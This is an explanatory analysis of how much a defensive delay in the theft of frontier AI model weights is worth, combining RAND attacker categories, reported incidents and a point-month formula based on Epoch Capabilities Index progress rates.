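# How to value a delay in the theft of frontier AI models

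## What it means to delay the theft of an AI model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. For the most capable models, they fill terabytes of storage. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and sell only access to those models over the internet. Anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could run the model without the company's consent, which makes them an obvious target for espionage.

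A defence that fails to keep an attacker out may still delay the theft. Suppose a developer can pay for a measure that makes theft by a foreign intelligence service take three months longer but does not prevent it. The delay can be valuable because AI models become outdated quickly. Three months later, the developer may have built a better model, and the service's own country may have built models closer in capability to the stolen one. The stolen copy would then be worth less than if the service had obtained it earlier, and whether the measure justifies its price depends on the size of that loss.

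### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), concentrated on weights because they embody the computing power, training data and accumulated improvements in technique that account for nearly all the expense of building a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Architecture is harder to keep secret than weights, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

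A copied set of weights works exactly as well as the original, but it is more dangerous in a thief's hands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that a thief could strip out the safeguards and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. The developer also cannot recall the copy.

The size of the file helps the defender, since terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a memo. But paying customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold it.

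### Why a state may succeed anyway

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale.

| Category | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
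| OC2 | One broadly capable specialist, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; also insiders with fewer resources but better access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, for a year, with state backing | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
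| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, for years, with state backing | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets, which could plausibly include a frontier AI model. An OC5 operation at the billion-dollar limit would cost roughly as much as a frontier training run was coming to cost in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), so theft at that price looks like a poor bargain. But training also takes advanced chips, which US export controls aim to keep from adversaries. RAND also notes that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs them much less than its full price.

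Defenders must guard against many kinds of attack, because strong protection against one leaves the others open. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, including unpatched software, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and the stray signals that equipment emits. US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft all had strong reasons to take security seriously, and all have suffered severe breaches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites experts who think that nobody can currently use commercial products and practices to defend internet-connected systems against states.

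The companies' stated defences were well below that level in 2025. According to AI Frontiers, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop most OC2 attackers. Bengio and colleagues expect that some improvements could come fairly quickly with coordinated effort, while others, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years. In the meantime, a developer worried about OC5 mostly chooses among measures that make theft slower, costlier or less likely.

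### What is publicly known

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND had earlier counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The two statements are compatible if leaks are counted separately from break-ins.

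The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then came in November 2026 and involved Fireworks AI, a startup that helps other companies run AI models (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The company had discovered misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October and at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. On 24 October intruders broke in again through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Chinese-language news report, says that Fireworks has confirmed unauthorised access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions "datasets and other AI-related data" but not weights, and attributes the first breach to a financially motivated criminal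 group. The case shows that intruders can reach weights through a supplier, but it falls well short of a state stealing a complete frontier model.

Other incidents can be mistaken for model theft. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had billed as too dangerous to release, by guessing its location. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, describes unauthorised use of the model, which a company can cut off once it notices. In September 2026 someone offered to sell code from the French developer Mistral. Mistral denied a new breach, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, observed that the code looked much like material from a leak in May.

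This empty record is weak evidence about how often states succeed, and it offers no data on how long they take. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Stolen models can also be hard to detect. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model and later use it to recognise a stolen copy, but this works only if the thief publishes the model or sells access to it. It would not expose an intelligence service that ran the model privately.

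### Stolen methods and imitated models

News reports often mention weight theft alongside two other ways of acquiring a rival's AI capability. A measure that slows the copying of weights may have no effect on the other two.

The first is the theft of research methods, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers. Methods can be stolen from code and documents or learned from staff, and some are short enough to leak in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights can be used at once, with no further research, while a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. However, a thief with those resources can apply the method to one model after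 another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers. An adversary that stole it before publication would have gained no model to run, but could have used it to improve every large language model it trained afterwards. The categories overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

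The second is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher". Just Security calls it a well-established and often legitimate technique. The student's developer can work from the teacher's answers alone, so the teacher's weights never leave their owner's servers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the three US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks on weights because the result mimics the original. For valuing a delay, it is better to treat distillation separately from the theft of weights. Distillation and stolen methods both improve the models a thief would have *without* taking any weights,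 and the better those models are, the less a stolen copy adds and the less a delay is worth.

### Three months on a timeline

The clock in such a calculation starts before a model's public release. According to AI Frontiers, the well-known commercial models spend months in internal use and testing before release, and a thief who wants the best models must steal them during that period. The *frontier* therefore means the most capable models that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones.

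The frontier advances in *generations*, new models that clearly raise their developer's best capability, as opposed to minor versions. The *generation spacing* (s) is the average number of months between generations, the *step size* (d) is the capability gained from one generation to the next, and the *pace* (g = d/s) is the average capability gained per month. The unit of capability is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds by combining results from many benchmarks. The scale is fixed at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. For illustration, if a generation arrives every 2 months and the pace is 1.25 points a month, each step is 2.5 points.

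The thief's *baseline* is the best capability it would have without stealing weights, whether from a model it trained, downloaded or distilled. The *baseline lag* (L) is the number of months by which the baseline trails the frontier. Here L is 7, the low end of the 7 to 10 months that The Cipher Brief cites for China.

The *delay* (D) runs from the moment a model becomes available to steal until the thief holds a complete copy. The *absorption time* (a) is how long the thief then needs to put the copy to effective use, assumed here to be 1 month. Suppose existing defences give a delay of 2 months and the developer's proposed measure would raise it to 5. If both sides improve at a steady pace, the theft of one model goes as follows.

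| Month | Developer | Thief's baseline, in points below Model 1 | Thief, without the measure | Thief, with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completes Model 1 | 8.75 | Begins the theft | Begins the theft |
| 2 | Completes Model 2 | 6.25 | Holds a copy | Still trying |
| 3 | | 5 | Uses Model 1 effectively | Still trying |
| 4 | Completes Model 3 | 3.75 | Uses Model 1 | Still trying |
| 5 | | 2.5 | Uses Model 1 | Holds a copy |
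| 6 | Completes Model 4 | 1.25 | Uses Model 1 | Uses Model 1 effectively |
| 7 | | 0 | Advantage gone | Advantage gone |

The measure cuts the time Model 1 is useful to the thief from four months to one, and its initial lead over anything else the thief has from 5 points to 1.25. In both cases the advantage ends in month 7, when the thief's own models catch up, so a three-month delay removes most of the theft's value. If the thief's own models did not improve, the same measure would only postpone an advantage that then lasted indefinitely.

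The natural unit for what the thief gains or loses is the *point-month*, one index point of extra capability held for one month. This unit counts all points and all months equally, though they may well not be equally important. An extra point could matter far more once models can do something newly dangerous, or during an international crisis. The *stakes weight* (w), which is unrelated to a model's weights, measures how much one extra point in the thief's hands matters at a given time.

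The table also assumes that the theft succeeds and that the thief wants only Model 1. Each generation has some probability of being stolen, the *theft chance* (p). Banerjee thinks an attacker might get only one chance, but would not be surprised by many, "because security is hard". If there are many, the developer's own progress works partly against it, because by the time the thief has a copy of Model 1, there is already a better model to steal. Model 2 offers the thief the same prospects as Model 1 did, two months later.

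## Adding up the capability gap over the months of delay

In the earlier timeline, a thief facing only the existing defences had a 5-point lead over its baseline in month 3 and none by month 7. The lead averaged 2.5 points over those four months, so the theft was worth 10 point-months. Multiplying the initial 5-point lead by four months would overstate the gain. The value of a delay is the difference between the point-months gained from an early theft and those gained from a late one.

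The illustrative calculations below use the earlier inputs (a pace of 1.25 points a month, a baseline lag of 7 months and an absorption time of 1 month) and cover a single model, which the thief obtains either at once or D months later.

### The thief's gain at one moment

Let C be the stolen model's capability and B(t) the thief's baseline, where t counts the months since the developer completed the model. The thief's gain at time t is

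gain(t) = C − B(t), or zero if B(t) is higher than C

The gain never falls below zero because a thief with a better model doesn't have to use the copy. C stays constant, while B(t) rises over time.

One could instead value the weights by the money they save the thief. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) equates their value with the cost of training an equally capable model, which has been falling about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. By that measure, a theft keeps 71% of its value after a three-month delay and still keeps 25% after a year. This may suit a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. An intelligence service presumably cares more about what the stolen model would let it do that it otherwise couldn't, which the capability gap measures more closely.

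### From one moment to a total

A delay changes the thief's position only between two dates. Without the delay, the thief starts using the model in month a. With it, the thief starts in month a + D. Before the first date the thief has no usable copy in either case, and after the second it has one in both. The value of the delay is the gain added up over the months in between:

V(D) = ∫ w(t) × gain(t) dt, from t = a to t = a + D

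The integral is the sum, over very short periods, of the gain times the length of the period times the stakes weight w(t). Here w is 1 throughout, so the answer is in point-months.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a closely related sum to model whether developers should release or withhold their weights. It adds up the harm an adversary can do from the date it obtains an adequate substitute for the withheld model, with theft as one of several ways to obtain one. If the adversary already has a substitute, withholding the model does not reduce the adversary's capability, which matches the floor of zero above.

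The main difference is that the adversary's advantage is permanent in Commey's model. Later years count for less only because of a discount rate, which is 0.35 a year in the illustrative baseline. With these assumptions, a three-month delay would remove only 8% of the harm from the adversary's access. In the base case here, the same delay removes 75% of the thief's gain without any discounting, because the thief's own models catch up.

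### The total at a steady pace

If both sides improve at the same steady pace, the integral is the area of a triangle. When the developer completes the model, the baseline trails it by L months of progress, or gL points. The baseline then gains g points a month, so the gap after t months is g(L − t). In the base case, the gap starts at 8.75 points. It falls to 7.5 points in month 1, when a thief who stole the model immediately can first use it, and to zero in month 7.

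On a graph of gain against time, the thief's gain is a right-angled triangle. The base is the L − a months in which the copy is useful, here 6, and the height is the lead on the first day of use, g(L − a), here 7.5 points. The area is the total gain from an immediate theft:

g(L − a)² / 2 = 1.25 × 6² / 2 = 22.5 point-months

That is equivalent to holding a constant 5-point lead for four and a half months.

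A delay cuts off the tall end of the triangle. The remainder is a smaller triangle with a base of L − a − D months and an area of g(L − a − D)² / 2. Subtracting it from the whole gives the value of the delay:

V(D) = g[(L − a)D − D²/2], for D up to L − a

For a three-month delay this comes to 1.25 × (18 − 4.5), or 16.9 point-months. The table gives the results for each whole month.

| Delay (months) | Gain left to the thief (point-months) | Gain removed in total | Gain removed by the latest month | Share removed |
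|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 0 | – | 0% |
| 1 | 15.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 31% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 56% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 16.9 | 4.4 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 21.9 | 1.9 | 97% |
| 6 | 0 | 22.5 | 0.6 | 100% |

The share left to the thief is (1 − D/(L − a))², which does not depend on the pace of progress. If both sides progressed twice as fast with the same lag in months, every figure in point-months would double, but the percentages would stay the same.

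### Why the first months count most

The first month of delay removes 6.9 point-months of the thief's advantage, and the sixth removes only 0.6. The advantage ends in month 7 whenever it starts, so each further month of delay removes the earliest month that remains, when the lead is largest.

The same measure is therefore worth less to a developer whose defences are already slow to break. In the earlier example, the new measure raised the delay from 2 months to 5. Those three extra months remove 9.4 point-months, compared with 16.9 if the theft would otherwise have been immediate, although they still remove 94% of the point-months that remained after the 2-month delay. If a developer starting from no delay buys two measures that add three months each, the second is worth 5.6 point-months, a third as much as the first. A claim that a product "adds three months" is of little use without knowing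 the developer's existing delay.

Diminishing returns also make an uncertain delay worth less than a certain one of the same average length. Suppose a measure has an even chance of holding the thief up for six months or failing completely. The average delay is three months, but the measure removes an average of 11.3 point-months of gain, compared with 16.9 for a certain three-month delay. In Commey's model, the adversary's wait is random in a less extreme way, with the same chance of success every month however long the adversary has been trying. A wait of this kind that averages three months removes an average of 12.8 point-months. Using the average delay in the formula therefore overstates the value, and the error grows with the spread of possible delays.

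### When a delay amounts to prevention

If the delay is L − a months (6 in the base case), the thief starts using the copy just as its own models match it, so it gains no capability even though the theft succeeds. Delaying the same theft beyond this saturation point is worth nothing. A five-month delay already removes 97% of the gain, so a developer has little reason to pay much for a sixth month.

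American trade secret law contains a similar idea. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, lets courts ban the use of a stolen secret. According to the official comment, the ban should last only as long as it takes to cancel the thief's "lead time" over honest competitors. The comment cites a 1974 dispute between two ski manufacturers, in which the court limited the ban to the time the defendant would have needed to discover the secrets lawfully, by independent development or by taking the product apart. That period plays the same role as the baseline lag. The court considered only the length of that period, while the triangle also accounts for how far ahead the thief is at each point.

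The saturation point moves with the lag, and the total gain changes faster because it depends on the square of L − a. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The base case uses the average, but using four or 14 months instead, with the other inputs unchanged, gives very different results.

| Baseline lag (months) | Total gain from immediate theft (point-months) | Removed by a three-month delay | Share removed |
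|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 100% |
| 7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 75% |
| 14 | 105.6 | 43.1 | 41% |

A delay is worth more against a thief far behind the frontier, but it achieves a smaller share of what preventing the theft would. A thief just behind the frontier has little to gain from stealing a model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that stolen weights are worth much to a buyer if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind. The formula supports him, since an immediate theft yields 0.6 point-months when the lag is two months.

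### Models arrive in steps

The thief's baseline stays flat until someone on the thief's side finishes a better model, and then it jumps. Using a triangle assumes instead that the baseline improves a little every day. For a fixed target, only the jumps change the gap between the stolen model and the baseline. The developer's later releases affect that gap only by helping the thief's side improve.

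If the baseline jumps by 2.5 points every two months, in months 1, 3, 5 and 7, the stolen model's lead is 6.25 points from month 1 to month 3, 3.75 points from month 3 to month 5, and 1.25 points from month 5 to month 7. The total is still 22.5 point-months, but the value of one extra month of delay depends on when it falls.

| Period denied to the thief | Next to the upgrade in month 3 | Value with steps (point-months) | Value with a smooth line |
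|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 to month 3 | Ends just before it | 6.25 | 5.6 |
| Month 2.5 to month 3.5 | Spans it | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Month 3 to month 4 | Starts just after it | 3.75 | 4.4 |

Both methods give 10 point-months over the whole period from month 2 to month 4. They also agree over any other two-month period before month 7, since each such period contains one full cycle of upgrades.

When a delay spans an upgrade, the thief loses only the use of the model during the delay. The upgrade at month 3 cuts the thief's lead from 6.25 points to 3.75 whether or not the copy was delayed, so crediting the 2.5-point drop to the delay would overstate the damage. A month of delay that spans the upgrade is worth less than the month before it, because the thief's lead would have been smaller for part of that month. Saturation is also more abrupt with steps. The sixth month of delay is worth 1.25 point-months,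 twice the smooth figure, and the seventh is worth nothing.

Real steps are less regular. In Epoch AI's dated scores, the best Chinese model from 19 May 2026 was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.55. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.33. This raised the Chinese best by 3.8 points, or about three months of progress at the base-case pace. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48, on 9 June. If a Chinese agency could have been using a stolen copy of Fable 5 that summer, and Chinese models set its baseline, it would have lost 8.9 point-months by going without the copy for the 30 days before Kimi K3 came out. It would have lost about 5.2 more over the following 30 days.

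These scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% intervals run from 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5, so the true gap after 16 July could have been several points larger or smaller. Release dates are also only a rough guide to when a state could first use a domestic model. A developer will seldom know when the thief's side will finish its next model, so the smooth line is a sensible average. The steps matter most for delays shorter than the time between upgrades, especially if a rival's release is known to be close.

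### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the thief takes the same model however long the theft is delayed. A thief who takes the newest model instead loses less from the delay, so the formula overstates the delay's value.

Assuming a steady pace looks reasonable for the recent past. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. That is 1.17 points a month, which would lower the base-case total from 22.5 to 21 point-months. But the pace can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that.

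A change in the pace of progress does not always affect the calculation. If the thief's side follows the frontier's path exactly seven months behind, its baseline still reaches the stolen model's level in month 7. The gap then depends on how fast the frontier rose in the seven months before the developer finished the model, so later acceleration does not change it.

The thief's side may not follow the same path, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the size of a capability gap, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the time the follower would need to catch a leader that stopped. The baseline lag is normally an estimate of the second, but the triangle should use the time the thief's side will take to match the stolen model. When progress is steady, these times are equal. In Gan's model they differ when the leader stops, because much of the follower's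 progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and this spread dwindles to nothing as the gap closes. A follower six months behind then needs 12 months to catch up, though Gan took both figures from a scenario, not from measurements.

This affects the value of a delay if the frontier stalls soon after the theft, for example because of an agreement to pause. Suppose that about 80% of the thief's progress comes from the leader, roughly the share that Gan infers from those two figures. In the base case, catching up with the stolen model would then take 14 months instead of 7. An immediate theft would be worth about 37 point-months, and a three-month delay would remove 18 of them, slightly more than before but less than half of the total.

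Even without a pause, converting a lag in months into points may give the wrong gap. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, but at 1.25 points a month, four months would be only 5 points. If the gap started at 8 points and closed evenly over four months, an immediate theft would yield 9 point-months, not the 5.6 in the table above. When a direct estimate of the gap in points is available, it is safer to use than a conversion.

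The sum also gives every point the same value, whether it widens a small lead or a large one. Epoch AI designed the index so that a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete in about half of its attempts.

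Other ways of counting give different results for the same three-month delay:

| What the thief's gain depends on | Share removed by a three-month delay |
|---|---|
| Being ahead at all, by any margin | 50% |
| Extra task length, if 5 points double it | 71% |
| Points of lead, as in the base case | 75% |
| Points of lead squared | 88% |

The first row would suit a single dangerous ability that the stolen model has and the thief's own models will lack until month 7. The thief could use that ability equally well on any day of the six months, so each month of delay removes a sixth of the value. The last row reflects the idea, which Commey also builds into the harm function, that a large capability gap does disproportionately more damage than a small one. In every row, the first three months of delay remove at least half of the value.

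The remaining assumption is that stealing the model does not change the thief's rate of progress. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A state that stole it could use it to build better models, and long after month 7 it might still be ahead of where it would have been without the theft. The triangle would then leave out much of the gain, and a six-month delay would no longer be equivalent to preventing the theft.

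## Estimating how often new models arrive and how large each step is

Every gain in point-months so far has been proportional to the pace of progress, which the base case sets at 1.25 points a month. A developer can estimate the pace from a list of models with their dates and scores, by dividing the rise in score by the number of months it took. The same list gives the generation spacing and the step size, once the developer decides which models count as generations.

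### How the index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, but a model needs results on only four of them to receive a score. The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, linking benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one. A good result on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than one on an easy benchmark. Linking benchmarks also lets the index cover many years of progress, although a single benchmark typically becomes too easy for AI models within one to three years.

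The score describes general capability, which may not be what a thief wants. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score but scored 167 for software engineering. Epoch AI also publishes an index of cyber capabilities, which would be relevant if the thief wanted the model for hacking. All these scores can be too high if a developer has tuned its models to do well on particular benchmarks.

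### What counts as a generation

In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon was a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon. A thief that already had Carbon would have little reason to steal Neon, so Neon is better treated as a minor version. If every release counted as a new generation, one would arrive about every six days, since Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 44 models released in the 259 days after GPT-5.

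OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 show how much the count depends on the rule. An earlier table from Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Release date | Score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.1 | +0.2 |
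| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 | +2.1 |

The score rose by 8.2 points in 8.5 months, or 0.97 points a month. Five models followed GPT-5, so on average a new model arrived every 1.7 months and scored 1.6 points higher than the one before. But GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 barely improved on GPT-5.3 Codex. A stricter rule for counting new models would leave out both, because neither clearly raised OpenAI's best capability.

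| What counts as a generation | Generations after GPT-5 | Spacing (months) | Step (points) | Pace (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every date on which OpenAI released a model that Epoch scored | 7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| Every main model | 5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Main models that beat the previous best | 4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| Main models at least 2 points above the last one counted | 3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.97 |

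The pace is the same in every row because it depends only on the first model, the last model and the time between them. A stricter rule makes the steps larger and the gaps longer in the same proportion. Taking the spacing and the step from different rows gives the wrong pace. For example, a spacing of 1.2 months and a step of 2.7 points would imply about 2.3 points a month, more than twice the true figure.

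The rule does affect the pace if it changes the first or last model. OpenAI also sells Pro versions of its models, which use more computation on each answer. In the September table, the pace is 1.0 points a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but 1.4 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Comparing only the Pro versions gives a third pace, 1.8, because GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5. A few months of releases from one company are too short a record to give a reliable pace.

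A longer period gives steadier estimates. From OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a new record in the September table. They arrived 1.7 months apart and raised the record by 2.2 points on average, a pace of 1.24 points a month. Counting only models at least 2.5 points above the last one counted gives an average spacing of 3.2 months, an average step of 4.2 points and a pace of 1.30 points a month.

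These records came from three companies, so they apply to a thief that would take the best model from any of them. A single developer deciding how to protect its own models should count its own generations. The spacing has no effect on the smooth formula for a single theft, but it matters when the thief can steal again, because it determines how soon a better target appears. In that case, the count should include only models that would justify another theft.

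For some thieves that could mean counting only new *base models*. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A developer can build several releases on one base model. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, infers from public information that two recent OpenAI base models were five to six months apart, much longer than the gaps between OpenAI's releases.

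### Errors larger than the steps

The uncertainty in one model's score is usually larger than the step from one model to the next. In the earlier table, the interval for GPT-5.5 is 155.4 to 165.8, which is more than six average steps wide. The September table's 90% interval is narrower, at 156.4 to 161.5, but is still about three steps wide. With GPT-5 fixed at 150, that interval implies a pace of 0.75 to 1.35 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An error of the same size matters less over a longer period, because the total rise is larger.

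*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains why Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026. The new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and makes it possible to calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A developer could use such probabilities instead of an arbitrary threshold in points, for example by counting a model as a new generation only if it had at least a 95% probability of being more capable than its predecessor.

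One weakness of the method is that its results depend on how perfect benchmark scores are treated, as Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

### Why scores from different dates do not mix

Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and test results, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model. GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 in an early Epoch AI table and 145.9 in the September one. The original GPT-4 scored 126.2 in September and 122 in Globaia's November chart of Epoch's data. Bogaart and colleagues report that the November change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. However, 1 point is a large part of a typical step.

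Combining scores from different sources can misstate the size of a step between models. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, while Bogaart and colleagues later give it 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. The rise from Astra to Fable 5.2 is therefore 5 points, but using Lee's score for Astra would make it 8.

Measuring from one of the two anchor models avoids this problem. Every refit keeps GPT-5 at 150, so its score can be compared with the latest score of any other model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, 15.1 months after GPT-5. The frontier rose 24 points in that time, or 1.59 points a month. Between the releases of GPT-5 and Fable 5, which came out in June, it rose 1.24 points a month.

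The latest score, from Fable 5.2, raised the average a great deal and may be an outlier. The trend line in Epoch's September data predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval reaching 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that interval, although the prediction and the score come from different refits. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

### Whether progress is speeding up

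Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by April 2026. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises without limit as it approaches a fixed date.

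A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. It also selected the models in four ways. In one, it drew a straight line between successive records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

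The main conclusions held for all four selections. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two straight lines fit them best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. But several accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the test could not establish a precise growth rate.

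WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which made a change harder to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Epoch warns that other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

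METR found a more recent acceleration at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, it examined the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR added other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

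The two accelerations may have the same cause. In a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break reflected OpenAI's acceleration and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. On this view, each company roughly doubled its pace once, when it learned to train reasoning models on a large scale. Epoch's September table is at least consistent with the dates. Anthropic's best score rose by 1.1 points a month from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and by 1.9 points a month from then to Fable 5.

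According to Globaia, METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. If that is right, the pace may keep rising as the models improve, but if nostalgebraist is right, it may settle at the new level. The data so far are not enough to tell which is right, so a developer should calculate the value of a delay at more than one pace. The table gives the value of a three-month delay at different paces, with the other base-case inputs unchanged.

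| Source of the estimate | Period | Pace (points a month) | Value of the delay (point-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | August 2025 to April 2026 | 0.97 | 13.0 |
| Epoch's trend for reasoning models | September 2024 to June 2026 | 1.17 | 15.8 |
| Base case | – | 1.25 | 16.9 |
| Frontier, GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | August 2025 to November 2026 | 1.59 | 21.5 |
| Anthropic's public models, Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 1.87 | 25.3 |
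| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | Since October 2025 | 2.42 | 32.6 |

The last row uses Anthropic's own version of the index, whose points may not match Epoch's exactly. The highest value is two and a half times the lowest, and this difference could easily decide whether a measure is worth its price. It would not change the ranking of two measures that differ only in the delay they add, because the pace multiplies both their values equally.

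Recent months deserve the most weight, because if the thief's side is seven months behind, the gap it faces is the frontier's rise over the last seven months. In the seven months to November 2026, that rise was about 15 points, well above the 8.75 in the base case, although this compares scores from two refits. If the seven months had started two weeks later, just after GPT-5.5 Pro came out, the rise would have been about 12. A short recent period gives a noisier estimate than a long one.

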